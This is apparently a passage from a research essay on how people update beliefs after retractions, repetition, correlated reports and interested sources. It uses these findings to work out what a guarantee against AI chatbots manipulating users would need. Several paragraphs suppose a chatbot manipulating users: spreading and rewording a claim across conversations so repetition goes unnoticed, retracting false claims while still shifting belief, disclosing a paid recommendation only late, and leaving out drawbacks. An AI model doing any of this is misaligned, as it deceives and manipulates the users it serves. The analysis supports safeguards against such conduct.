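The feedback had a likelihood ratio of 1, since the experimenters chose it without regard to ability. A Bayesian who learns this should return to her starting belief. Ross and his colleagues did generally remove participants' false beliefs about themselves through a longer conversation in which they also described perseverance and how it works.

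The standard example of continued influence comes from Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, who had people read a story about a warehouse fire. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes this kind of task, in which participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an unfolding event. An early message implies that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one corrects this. Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many answers still rely on the liquids, even when participants remember the correction. In one case, a retraction from a police officer investigating the fire had no measurable effect.

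Johnson and Seifert found that people kept using the claim if it explained the fire, but not if the story mentioned the liquids only in passing. In an earlier paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), they had shown that people also use a retracted claim for inferences they could only have drawn after the retraction. A retracted claim can therefore lead to new conclusions, in addition to old ones surviving as the students' opinions of their own ability did.

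### How much remains?

To measure how much influence a retracted claim keeps, experimenters need a control group that never saw it. Comparing people's beliefs before and after the retraction shows only how much that influence fell.

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of the false claim, but the remaining effect was small, with a correlation of 0.05 (p = .045), or about 0.1 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who saw the claim and its correction would rely on the claim more than a randomly chosen person who saw neither about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

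Other estimates are much larger. A meta-analysis of 6,878 participants by Man-pui Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracin and colleagues put the influence that remains after a retraction at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw the claim and its retraction would believe the claim more than a random person who saw neither 70% to 77% of the time.

Chan and Albarracin later examined corrections of false claims about science and concluded that they were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result, an average effect of 0.11, comes from averaging two different quantities: the amount of false belief that corrections removed and the amount that remained, counted as negative. The blog Data Colada compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging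 the five pounds lost with the five not lost, counted as negative, gives zero even though the dieter lost weight.

Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their method in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They say they never claimed that corrections had no effect, and that a score of zero means only that corrections removed as much of the false belief as they left. The effect of corrections alone was 0.39 standard deviations. They combined the two quantities partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both.

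The critics are right that the combined score does not measure whether corrections work. It is also of little use to a verifier, which must measure separately the influence that remains after a correction. But the reply contains a useful warning about publication bias. Studies that found weak effects seem to be missing from the literatures on both correction and persistence, so published averages may exaggerate both how much influence a correction removes and how much it leaves.

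The effect may also be absent in some settings. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on whether a retracted accusation continues to damage a person's reputation. One found a small effect and the other two found none.

### What helps

Johnson and Seifert reduced the effect by giving people another plausible cause of the fire, which worked better than just denying the first one. Even this often leaves some influence, as Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) note in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Warnings help too, but *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that some influence remained after a detailed warning about the effect. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers also relied less on a retracted claim when the correction explicitly reminded them of it, perhaps because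 they noticed the contradiction.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well when they came late, when the source of the original claim was credible, or when people had encountered the claim several times.

### When a Bayesian should keep part of the belief

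A Bayesian treats a retraction as new evidence, so a retracted claim keeps some influence if the retraction is weaker evidence than the original report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that stored chemicals caused a fire. A news report that blames the chemicals has a likelihood ratio of 9, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, or 69%. The next day a spokesman says that the chemicals were not involved. She would expect this statement in 60% of cases where the chemicals were not involved and in 20% of cases where they were to blame. The retraction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and her odds fall to 3:4, or 43%. She would return to 20% only if the retraction were as strong as the report, with a ratio of 1/9.

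The same approach explains why evidence for another cause helps correct the belief. Suppose that she also gave arson a 20% chance at first, and that investigators now find evidence ten times as probable under arson as under any other cause. Her belief that the chemicals were responsible then falls from 43% to 19%, even though she trusts the spokesman no more than before.

*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) treats a claim and its retraction as contradictory testimony from sources that may be unreliable. The two statements are not independent, because the second source speaks after the first and usually knows what the first one said. Under these assumptions, a Bayesian may end up believing the claim more than she did before hearing either statement, and trusting the sources less.

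Their account makes a testable prediction about people who accept a retraction. Suppose the retraction says that the reporter made the story up, and our reader gives this a probability t. If the story was invented, she should be at 20%, and otherwise at 69%, so her belief should be

t × 20% + (1 − t) × 69%

At t = 50%, her belief in the claim is about 45%. At t = 95%, it is 22%, only two points above where she started. Rational doubt can therefore explain a large remaining influence only in people who strongly doubt the retraction.

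### Do people follow this model?

In two experiments with 151 and 146 participants, reported in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) varied the credibility of the sources of a claim and its retraction. When the claim's source was more credible than the retraction's, the claim continued to influence people by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When the claim's source was less credible, the influence disappeared. Both results fit the Bayesian account.

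In the second experiment, however, the claim kept its influence even when the sources were equally credible, with an effect above 0.5. Hey and colleagues say that a rational account cannot explain this. I think that goes too far, because equally credible people can make statements of unequal strength. For example, "We have no evidence that the company did it" is a weaker statement than "The company did it".

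*Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), an earlier paper on the Bayesian account, raises a more serious difficulty. The researchers gave 101 people four news stories. Some participants read a claim and its retraction, while a control group never saw the claim. Participants estimated how reliable the sources were and how likely each source was to make a mistake, and the researchers built a Bayesian model from the average answers. Under this model, belief in the claim should stay above its starting level after the retraction.

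The researchers then measured the claim's influence in two ways:

- **Indirectly:** participants rated their agreement with statements about the story. Those who had read the claim and its retraction agreed more with statements that relied on the claim than the control group did, which is the usual continued influence effect.
- **Directly:** participants gave the probability that the claim was true. Those who had read the claim and its retraction gave *lower* probabilities than the control group.

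A Bayesian uses one probability for the claim in every question, so that probability cannot be both too high and too low. The model also got the direct answers wrong, since people who should have kept some of their belief under the model did not. That failure is weaker evidence, because the researchers inferred the starting belief from the control group's answers instead of measuring it. They also chose the four stories from a set of eight because these showed the largest effects.

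*The Implications of Corrections: Then Why Did You Mention It?*, by Bush, Johnson and Seifert, suggests another explanation for the indirect answers. Readers may assume that a story would not bring up a cause and then deny it unless the cause mattered. Somebody who agrees that drink-driving is relevant to a story may be guessing what the story is about, without believing that the driver was drunk.

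In the 2020 paper, which also had 101 participants, Desai and colleagues looked at individuals and found that many accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, but very few could carry out the complicated update that follows from them. The model is therefore better at showing that some continued influence is reasonable than at describing how people arrive at it.

Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) found a closer match to Bayesian predictions in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*. They asked 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans how likely it was that a fictional politician had taken a bribe. One prosecutor accused him, and a second later said he had not taken it. Belief in the bribe rose by 7 to 9 points after the accusation. After the correction, it was within 3 points of its starting level, whether the politician belonged to the participant's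 party, the other party or no stated party. The researchers built a Bayesian model from each participant's own estimates. Participants believed in the bribe significantly less than these models predicted after the accusation, but their answers no longer differed significantly from the predictions after the correction. However, the accusation had changed beliefs so little that a lingering effect of a few points would have been hard to detect, and the researchers only asked directly about the bribe.

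### People who say they accept the correction

People can remember a retraction without believing it, so remembering it well does not make continued influence irrational, although many researchers think it does. Sanna and colleagues cite work by O'Rear and Radvansky, who found continued influence only among people who did not believe the correction. If that holds generally, the Bayesian account explains much more of the evidence than its critics think.

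This still does not explain why the invented scores kept their influence on students who accepted that their results were random. The students might have had some reason to distrust experimenters who had just admitted to deceiving them, but by the calculation above, a small doubt preserves only a little of the score's influence. A more plausible explanation is that a student who hears that she has done well remembers other occasions when she read people correctly. She keeps these memories after the score is retracted and treats them as independent evidence, although she looked for them because of the score. In Bayesian terms, she uses a misspecified likelihood for evidence that she selected herself.

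Timing provides another test, because under Bayes' rule the order in which a person learns things should not matter. Suppose our reader gives the report a ratio of 9, then learns that its author is a blogger with a record of misleading people, whose reports warrant a ratio of only 2. She should lower her belief from 69% to 33%, the same belief she would hold if she had known about the blogger from the start.

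Hey and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper with 435 people in Britain, who read about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in a river. One source blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence of this. Each source was either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. Some participants learned who each source was just before reading its statement, and others only after answering questions about what they thought had happened. About 45 minutes later, all of them rated statements that repeated the claim or followed from it.

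Participants who knew the sources in advance agreed more with the claim if it came from a credible journalist, and less if a credible journalist retracted it. For participants who learned about the sources afterwards, credibility made no detectable difference to the final ratings. Before they learned who was speaking, these participants had agreed with the claim about as much as those who knew it came from a credible journalist.

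The experiment used one story, and participants may have forgotten the descriptions of the sources by the final test, though Hey and colleagues consider that unlikely. It also had no group that never read the claim, so it measures the effect of credibility but not all of the claim's remaining influence. It is still strong evidence against a model in which people reweigh what they have already heard.

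### Can a guarantee rely on correction?

A specification might permit any influence that a correction can undo. Verifying it requires measuring the *residue*, the difference in belief between people who have seen a claim and its correction and similar people who have seen neither. In the fire example, the correction lowers the reader's belief by 26 points but leaves a residue of 23 points. If she acts on beliefs above 40%, the correction has not changed what she does.

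An average residue can be misleading. If all users start at 20%, and after the correction half are at 40% and half at 0%, the average is back at 20% even though no user has returned to their original belief.

The small effects that remain after retractions also accumulate. The report and its half-trusted retraction together multiply the reader's odds by 3. If she hears a second report of the same strength, followed by a similar retraction, and treats them as new evidence, her odds triple again and she reaches 69%, the same as if she had heard a single report that nobody corrected. A system could therefore retract every false claim it makes and still lead her to almost any belief. If each corrected claim multiplies her odds by at most k, then n claims multiply them by at most k^n, as with the motive factor in the previous section. A factor of 1.1 raises a belief of 20% to 21.6%, a change most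 experiments would miss, but twenty such claims raise it to 63%.

We can't take k from the averages in existing experiments, because the researchers chose the claims and most participants read one claim and one correction about an event that did not concern them. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when people trust the source of a claim or hear the claim many times before it is corrected, and a chatbot can produce both conditions.

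Late disclosure has the same weakness. Suppose an assistant recommends a product throughout a conversation and reveals only at the end that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. The disclosure restores the user's earlier belief only if she discounts what she has already heard. The participants who learned about their sources late did not do this. A specification should therefore require disclosure before the advice. The longer explanation that Ross and his colleagues gave is a partial exception, but they tested it on beliefs about one's own ability at an unfamiliar task, not on advice from a trusted source.

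Developers could measure how much influence a claim keeps after correction by randomly assigning users to see the claim, the claim and its correction, or neither. They would then test both the probability users give to the claim and the conclusions they draw later. Without such measurements, a verifier has to treat a corrected claim as if nobody had corrected it.

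## Does repetition persuade without new evidence?

People often believe a claim more after hearing it again, even when the repetition adds no evidence. Two errors can cause this. In the *illusory truth effect*, a statement seems truer because people have seen or heard it before. In *correlation neglect*, people treat reports that share a source as if they were independent, so they count the same evidence several times. The difference matters for a guarantee against manipulation because the illusory truth effect levels off after a few repetitions, while a sender who exploits correlation neglect can in theory produce any belief.

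### Familiar statements seem truer

Hasher and colleagues first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment. Participants rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions. Some were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some were false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). In the second and third sessions, participants had already seen half of the statements. Their ratings of these repeated statements rose from session to session, by as much for false statements as for true ones.

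Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies and found that repetition raised truth ratings. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, and 0.53 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) analysed 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect, which suggested publication bias. After correcting for this bias, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, people rate a repeated statement as truer than a comparable new one about 60% of the time.

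Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested 567 people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. They found the effect at all four delays, so it also doesn't depend on a selective reading of old data.

Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repetition makes people more inclined to accept statements that contradict what they know, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal, so knowing the right answer is not a reliable defence. According to *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), they explained this with a model in which the ease of reading a statement outweighs knowledge. Bowes and Fazio say in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026) that repetition makes even highly implausible statements seem truer, but Ye and colleagues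 write that it does not reliably do so for extremely implausible ones.

The most common explanation is *processing fluency*, the feeling of ease or difficulty that accompanies a mental task. People read a statement more easily the second time and take the ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in a legible font or clear speech, even without repetition. The effect seems to depend on how easy a statement feels compared with the statements around it, since *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* notes that the effect occurs reliably only when people see familiar and unfamiliar statements together.

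### Each repetition adds less

Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, but an advertiser or a chatbot can repeat it far more often. Hassan and Barber therefore showed 57 people trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times and asked how interesting the statements were. A week later, participants rated these statements and some new ones for truth, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating |
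|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

A single earlier exposure raised the rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised it by another 0.61. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures were not significant. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that further exposures keep raising the rating, but soon by too little to matter.

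A verifier could therefore allow for the illusory truth effect with one factor for each claim, instead of a new factor for each repetition, but it would need the factor for the most susceptible users. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 judgments in two 33-day experiments with 113 and 430 people. They found that repetition consistently affected some people more than others, so a system that talks to the same user for weeks could find out how susceptible she is.

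### Is familiarity evidence?

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* argues that people tend to surround themselves with trustworthy people and reliable news sources, so a statement they have met before is probably more likely to be true than one they haven't. On this view, the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe familiar statements more, is an ordinary Bayesian update. Suppose a reader has already met 30% of the true statements on some subject and 20% of the false ones. Familiarity then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so if she is undecided about a statement that seems familiar, she should raise her belief from 50% to 60%.

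This defence doesn't quite fit the experiments, because participants usually had no reason to think that the experimenter repeated true statements more often than false ones. Hassan and Barber told their participants that some statements would appear more than once. Participants who had forgotten where they had come across a statement could reasonably treat its familiarity as evidence, but if that explained the effect, it should be weak when they have had no time to forget. In the studies that Ye and colleagues analysed, the effect averaged 0.46 standard deviations when the test followed immediately, no smaller than the overall average.

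The defence fails completely when the sender controls the repetition. If a company repeats a slogan whether or not it is true, the slogan becomes equally familiar in both cases, so its familiarity has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who still gives it a ratio of 1.5 is using a misspecified likelihood, like the naive chatbot user in the second section. If dishonest senders repeat themselves more than honest ones, the correct ratio is below 1, and familiarity should make the reader less confident in the claim.

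People can in principle learn to distrust claims that are easy to read. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which the illusory-truth effect reversed after participants came to associate ease of reading with falsehood. But exposure to advertising alone does not seem to teach people this. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* reports the effect under both high and low exposure to advertising.

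Repetition can also reduce belief when it is too obvious. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a sentence about the benefits of microcredit up to seven times. Readers trusted the speaker less and suspected an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief in the sentence. A chatbot could avoid this by spreading a claim over many conversations and rewording it. Ye and colleagues found no sign that rewording makes repetition less persuasive, though only 16 of their 366 estimates came from reworded statements.

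Repetition had a smaller effect on perceived truth when participants had to judge whether statements were true at the first encounter (0.10 standard deviations) than when they had read them passively (0.47). This protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Telling people that a *particular* statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that they rated it as less true than a new one. Simple labels alone, however, had no reliable effect in the few studies that tried them.

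### One report counted ten times

Repetition can persuade through correlation neglect, the mistake of treating related reports as independent, even when the repeated statement doesn't feel familiar. Suppose a reader thinks it 30% likely that a local factory will close. An anonymous employee claims that it will, and she gives this claim a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her odds should rise from 3:7 to 9:14, which is a belief of about 39%. Ten news sites then publish the employee's claim, each in its own words and without naming the source. They add no evidence, so 39% is still correct. If she takes them for ten independent reports, she multiplies her original 3:7 odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and ends at 96%.

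Being partly aware of the overlap doesn't protect her. If she gives every report after the first only half its weight, her belief still reaches 80%, and further reports can bring her as close to certainty as the sender likes. She is safe only if the later reports lose weight quickly. If each report counts half as much as the one before it, her belief never exceeds 49%, however many sites repeat the claim.

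Hassan and Barber's participants did not make the mistake of treating each repetition as independent evidence. If we read their scale as running evenly from 0% to 100%, which is only an approximation, belief rose from 53% for new statements to 65% after one exposure and 77% after 27. Compared with new statements, the odds were about 1.7 times as high after one exposure and 3.1 times as high after 27. If each exposure had multiplied the odds by 1.7, they would have risen more than a millionfold after 27. People are presumably more likely to count the same evidence repeatedly when the reports appear to come from different sources.

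In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) model a social network in which everyone makes this error. They call it *persuasion bias*, a failure to allow for repetition in the information one receives. This bias gives well-connected people more influence than the accuracy of their information warrants, because their opinions reach others by several routes and come back to them as apparent confirmation.

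Repeated averaging can give a well-connected person far too much influence. In a simple example, eleven people start with equally good information, and one of them talks with all the others, who do not talk with one another. In every round, each person adopts the average of her own opinion and those she has just heard. When the group agrees, the initial opinion of the person in the middle accounts for 11/31, or 35%, of the shared opinion, and that of each other person for about 6%. With correct reasoning, each would account for 9%. A chatbot that talks with many people who know one another would be in a similar position to the person in the middle.

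### Do people count correlated reports separately?

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this by giving two groups of 47 people the same information in different forms. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers, A to D, produced independent, equally reliable estimates. In one task the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0.

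The first group saw these four numbers. The second saw A's estimate of 12, followed by the average of A and B (10.5), of A and C (11), and of A and D (6). The instructions explained the procedure, and participants had to answer control questions about it before starting. The second group could therefore recover the original numbers. B's estimate, for example, is 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9. Both groups should have answered 7.75. A person who ignored the overlap and averaged the four messages would have answered 9.88, because all four include A's estimate.

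Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 means correct treatment of the overlap and 1 means ignoring it completely. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping messages and 0.05 in the other. Higher pay only reduced the first group's median to 0.65. The error also cost participants money, as those with overlapping messages earned an average of €10.25 at normal pay, compared with €12.92 for the others.

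Most participants corrected for the overlap either fully or hardly at all, and those with better cognitive skills were more likely to correct for it. A model that assigns everyone the average degree of neglect would therefore describe few people accurately.

Further versions of the experiment suggest that people have more trouble noticing the overlap than calculating with it. The median score was 0.00 with only two messages and rose to 0.25 when the researchers added more messages without making the arithmetic harder. In another version, the same people worked on both kinds of task, which drew their attention to the difference, and the vast majority answered correctly. Outside the laboratory, readers have no diagram showing who copied from whom, so they may well make the error more often than these participants.

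The experiment leaves open whether repetition would strengthen beliefs without limit. A participant who averages messages can move towards 12 but never beyond it, however often she hears that number. A Bayesian would also average independent estimates of this kind, so the result does not show how the same person would combine ten reports that a factory will close. Correlation neglect is dangerous mainly for people who multiply the likelihood ratios of such reports. Multiplying would take her to 96%, whereas averaging the probabilities that the reports support would leave her at 39%.

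### A few careful people in a network

Averaging can still mislead people when a sender interferes with what they hear. In *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius model a network of people who want to know, for example, whether a vaccine is safe. These people receive genuine news and exchange opinions with their neighbours. A sender may be honest and not interfere, or may secretly add misleading stories to the news that selected people receive.

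Some people in the model are Bayesians who recognise that such a sender may exist. Others treat every story as independent and genuine, and average their conclusions with their neighbours' opinions. Mostagir and colleagues prove that, given enough time, the sender never manipulates the Bayesians into the wrong choice but may mislead a large share of the averagers. They report experiments by Chandrasekhar and colleagues in which about 10% of Indian villagers and about half of a group of college students behaved like Bayesians.

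The Bayesians also protect others by passing on correct opinions, but how well this works depends on the network. In a dense network, a fixed number of Bayesians, in any positions, is enough to protect everyone, even as the network grows. In a sparse one, the number needed may grow with the network, and the Bayesians' positions matter. A guarantee based on testing users one at a time would not account for this, because a user's safety depends partly on whom she talks to.

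### Any belief in any state

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, worked out how far a sender can lead somebody who multiplies. Their receiver knows exactly how reliable each message is, and her only error is to assume that the messages are independent once the truth is given. Let p(ω) be her prior for hypothesis ω, and let μᵢ(ω) be the probability she would reach after seeing message i alone. After m messages, her belief in ω is proportional to

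μ₁(ω) × μ₂(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) / p(ω)^(m−1)

Dividing this expression by its sum over all hypotheses gives the probability. Each μᵢ already contains the prior, so the product contains it m times, and dividing by p(ω)^(m−1) leaves one copy. With two hypotheses, the formula amounts to multiplying her prior odds by each message's likelihood ratio.

After a single message, she believes exactly what a Bayesian would. Azrieli and Das point out that the underreacting receiver in the fourth section, by contrast, already errs on the first message. In an experiment with only single messages, she would therefore look like a perfect Bayesian.

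If the sender wants the receiver to hold the same belief whatever the truth is, copying one message is enough. The prosecutor in the second section could get at most 60% of defendants convicted. Now he runs a single test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 92% of innocent ones, and has ten laboratories report the result separately. The judge knows how weak the test is, and one report would raise her belief in guilt only from 30% to 32%. But she treats the ten reports as ten separate tests, reaches 50%, and convicts. Under the formula of Levy and colleagues, the prosecutor gets 94% of defendants convicted with ten laboratories and more than 99% with a hundred. With ten reports, the judge's average belief is 47% instead of 30%, so Bayes plausibility no longer holds.

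Copying reports is not enough for a sender who wants a customer to believe the opposite of the truth, such as a dealer who wants to sell faulty cars at high prices and buy sound ones cheaply. A customer who reads each report correctly will take it as a sign that a car is sound only if such reports are more common for sound cars than for faulty ones. Copies of these reports must then also be more common for sound cars. So if half the cars are sound, copying can mislead her about at most half of all cars.

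The dealer can do better by making the reports disagree in a planned way. Suppose that he provides ten reports on each car, that each report is correct 60% of the time, and that he wants the customer to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. For a sound car, he arranges the following:

- In one case out of three, all ten reports say that the car is sound.
- In the other two cases, four reports say that it is sound and six say that it is faulty.

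He does the reverse for faulty cars. Each report is correct with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, as the customer believes. When she sees six wrong reports against four correct ones, four from each side cancel, and the remaining two each have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Her odds for the wrong answer are then 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. The dealer misleads her two times out of three, although a single report could have done so only two times out of five.

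The proof of the general theorem extends this idea. A customer who expects independent reports also expects close to 60% of them to be correct, so she takes a small majority for the wrong side as strong evidence that it is correct. The dealer therefore needs only a few more wrong reports than right ones to mislead her, and he makes up for them with occasional cases in which every report is right. The lower the advertised accuracy of each report, the fewer of these cases he needs to maintain it on average. With a hundred reports advertised as 55% accurate each, he can mislead her about 87% of the time by showing her 52 wrong reports and 48 right ones.

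Levy and colleagues prove that this works for any finite number of hypotheses. For each possible truth, the sender chooses the belief he wants the receiver to hold. As the number of messages grows, the probability that her belief ends up arbitrarily close to the one he chose approaches 100%.

### Limits on single messages don't add up

The theorem implies that a specification cannot limit the total effect of many messages on the kind of user it models by forbidding only single messages that the user would find strong evidence for a false claim. In the theorem's construction, each message's likelihood ratio approaches 1 as the number of messages grows. With enough messages, each one therefore falls below any limit set above 1, while their total effect remains large.

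The car buyer from the first section would buy a faulty car if her odds rose by a factor of more than 4.5. If each message is limited to a ratio of 1.1, 16 copies of a message at that limit are enough to persuade her. With a limit of 1.01, it takes 152 copies, which a campaign with many accounts could post in an hour.

Limiting both the strength and the number of messages does work. Levy and colleagues noted in the 2018 version of their paper that a sender with finitely many messages faces strict bounds, because the receiver still reads each message correctly. Ten messages with a ratio of at most 1.1 can multiply the buyer's odds by no more than 2.6. That raises her belief to 46%, which is too low for her to buy.

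Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst-case scenario. Their sender can plan and commit to the whole pattern of messages, and their receiver suspects nothing, even after hundreds of reports that never disagree. Many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants would have noticed such copying if the copying was simple enough. A system could help the others by flagging when two of its claims rest on the same source. A verifier could check these flags without a model of the user if it had a record of where each claim came from.

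This would not address repetition from elsewhere. A user who asks three assistants for independent opinions may get three answers based on the same web page. Each assistant could stay within its own limit and disclose its sources, yet the user could still count the same evidence three times by multiplying the three likelihood ratios.

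## Do people discount sources that have something to gain?

A Bayesian who knows that a source wants to sell her something gives little weight to its praise and treats its silence as bad news. If everyone reasoned this way, a seller who could not lie would be unable to hide anything. In experiments, people discount interested sources, but often too little. This matters for a guarantee because the limits in the second section hold only for receivers who know how the sender picks its messages. Telling users about a system's interests seems like an easy way to give them that knowledge.

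### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose that every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 5, with all five scores equally common. The seller can show the certificate or say nothing, but he can't forge it, and he wants the buyer's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that predicts what will happen:

1. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would estimate every car at 3, the average. Sellers of cars that scored 4 or 5 would do better by showing theirs.
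2. The cars without certificates now score 1, 2 or 3, so buyers estimate them at 2. Sellers of cars that scored 3 therefore show their certificates too.
3. The remaining cars score 1 or 2, and buyers estimate them at 1.5, so sellers of cars that scored 2 join in.
4. Only the sellers of cars that scored 1 stay silent, and buyers know what their silence means.

Economists call this *unraveling*. If it worked on real people, a ban on false statements would be a much better proxy for a ban on misleading them. If an assistant praised a fund's returns and left out its fees, for example, users would infer that the fees were high.

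Unraveling requires the buyer to know that the seller has a certificate. Suppose that only half of all cars have been inspected, and buyers can't tell which. Sellers whose cars scored 1 or 2 can withhold their certificates and be mistaken for sellers who have none, and a perfect Bayesian estimates the score of a car without a certificate at 2.6. Users of a chatbot are often in this position, because when it doesn't mention a drawback, they can't tell whether it withheld the information or didn't have it.

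### Too little suspicion of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in a simple game where senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

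Unraveling has also failed outside the laboratory. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) cites field studies that document this for nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades. It also cites experiments in which senders deliberately obscured evidence they could not falsify.

Users of an AI system may find feedback harder to get than participants in an experiment do. A participant can learn the true number after each round, but someone who takes an assistant's advice on a pension may not find out for decades what the advice left out. Even then, she may not connect any loss to the omission.

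Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a model in 2005, *cursed equilibrium*, that can describe this lack of suspicion. A cursed buyer knows how often sellers stay silent, but she partly ignores the fact that their silence depends on what they know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the error, and her belief after any message is

χ × prior + (1 − χ) × correct Bayesian posterior

With χ = 0.6, sellers of cars that scored 1 or 2 stay silent, so the true average of the silent cars is 1.5. The buyer estimates their average at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. A seller whose car scored 2 gains by staying silent, because the buyer overestimates his car, so unraveling stops before he discloses.

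A verifier could work with this model. The buyer's belief always lies between her prior and the belief of a correctly informed Bayesian, so her posteriors average to the prior, and the p/q limit from the second section holds for a single message. The formula is the same as for the underreacting receiver in the fourth section. If the cursed buyer makes the error again with every message, that section's looser limit on false certainty therefore applies to her too. But the model assumes she knows how often the sender sends each message overall, which few users know about a chatbot.

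### Taking an interested sender's word

Unlike a certificate, which proves what it states, most advice is *cheap talk*, which is free to give and can't be checked by the listener. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested how far people trust it. In each round, a computer showed the sender one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender made a claim about the number to the receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most if the action matched the true number. Senders earned most if the action was higher than the true number by an amount d that both players knew.

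When d is 4, a Bayesian receiver should ignore the sender. Suppose she started by believing him. A sender who saw 1 would say 5, one who saw 3 would say 7, and all the others would say 9. If she allowed for this, she would respond to "9" with 7, the average of 5, 7 and 9. But a sender who saw 3 wants her to choose 7, so he would say 9 as well. She would then respond to "9" with 6. A sender who saw 1 wants 5, and 6 is close enough that he would also say 9. Every sender would now say 9, so the message would carry no information and she should choose 5.

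The table compares the correlations Cai and Wang observed with those the theory predicts if senders reveal as much as it allows.

| d | True number and message: predicted | Observed | Message and action: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Receivers took the sender's interest into account, relying on messages less as d grew. But at d = 4 they still relied heavily on messages, which cost them money. They earned 65.8 points per round on average, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5.

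Some of these senders told the truth, so ignoring the messages was not the best response. When a sender said 5, the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, but it averaged 3.25. A receiver who knew this would have chosen 3. The messages therefore contained information that a well-informed Bayesian could have used, but receivers did worse with the messages than they would have without them.

Cai and Wang also found no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds at d = 4, even though each round ended with a summary of the true number, the message and both payoffs. Receivers met a new partner every time, which may have made it hard to learn how senders behave in general. The results hardly changed when senders had only a noisy signal of the number, which suggests that receivers were not simply deferring to an expert.

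Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that Taiwanese participants behaved similarly to the Californian students. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that the departures from theory persist when senders write free text instead of numbers, and that senders benefit from free text more than receivers do.

### How many steps ahead do people think?

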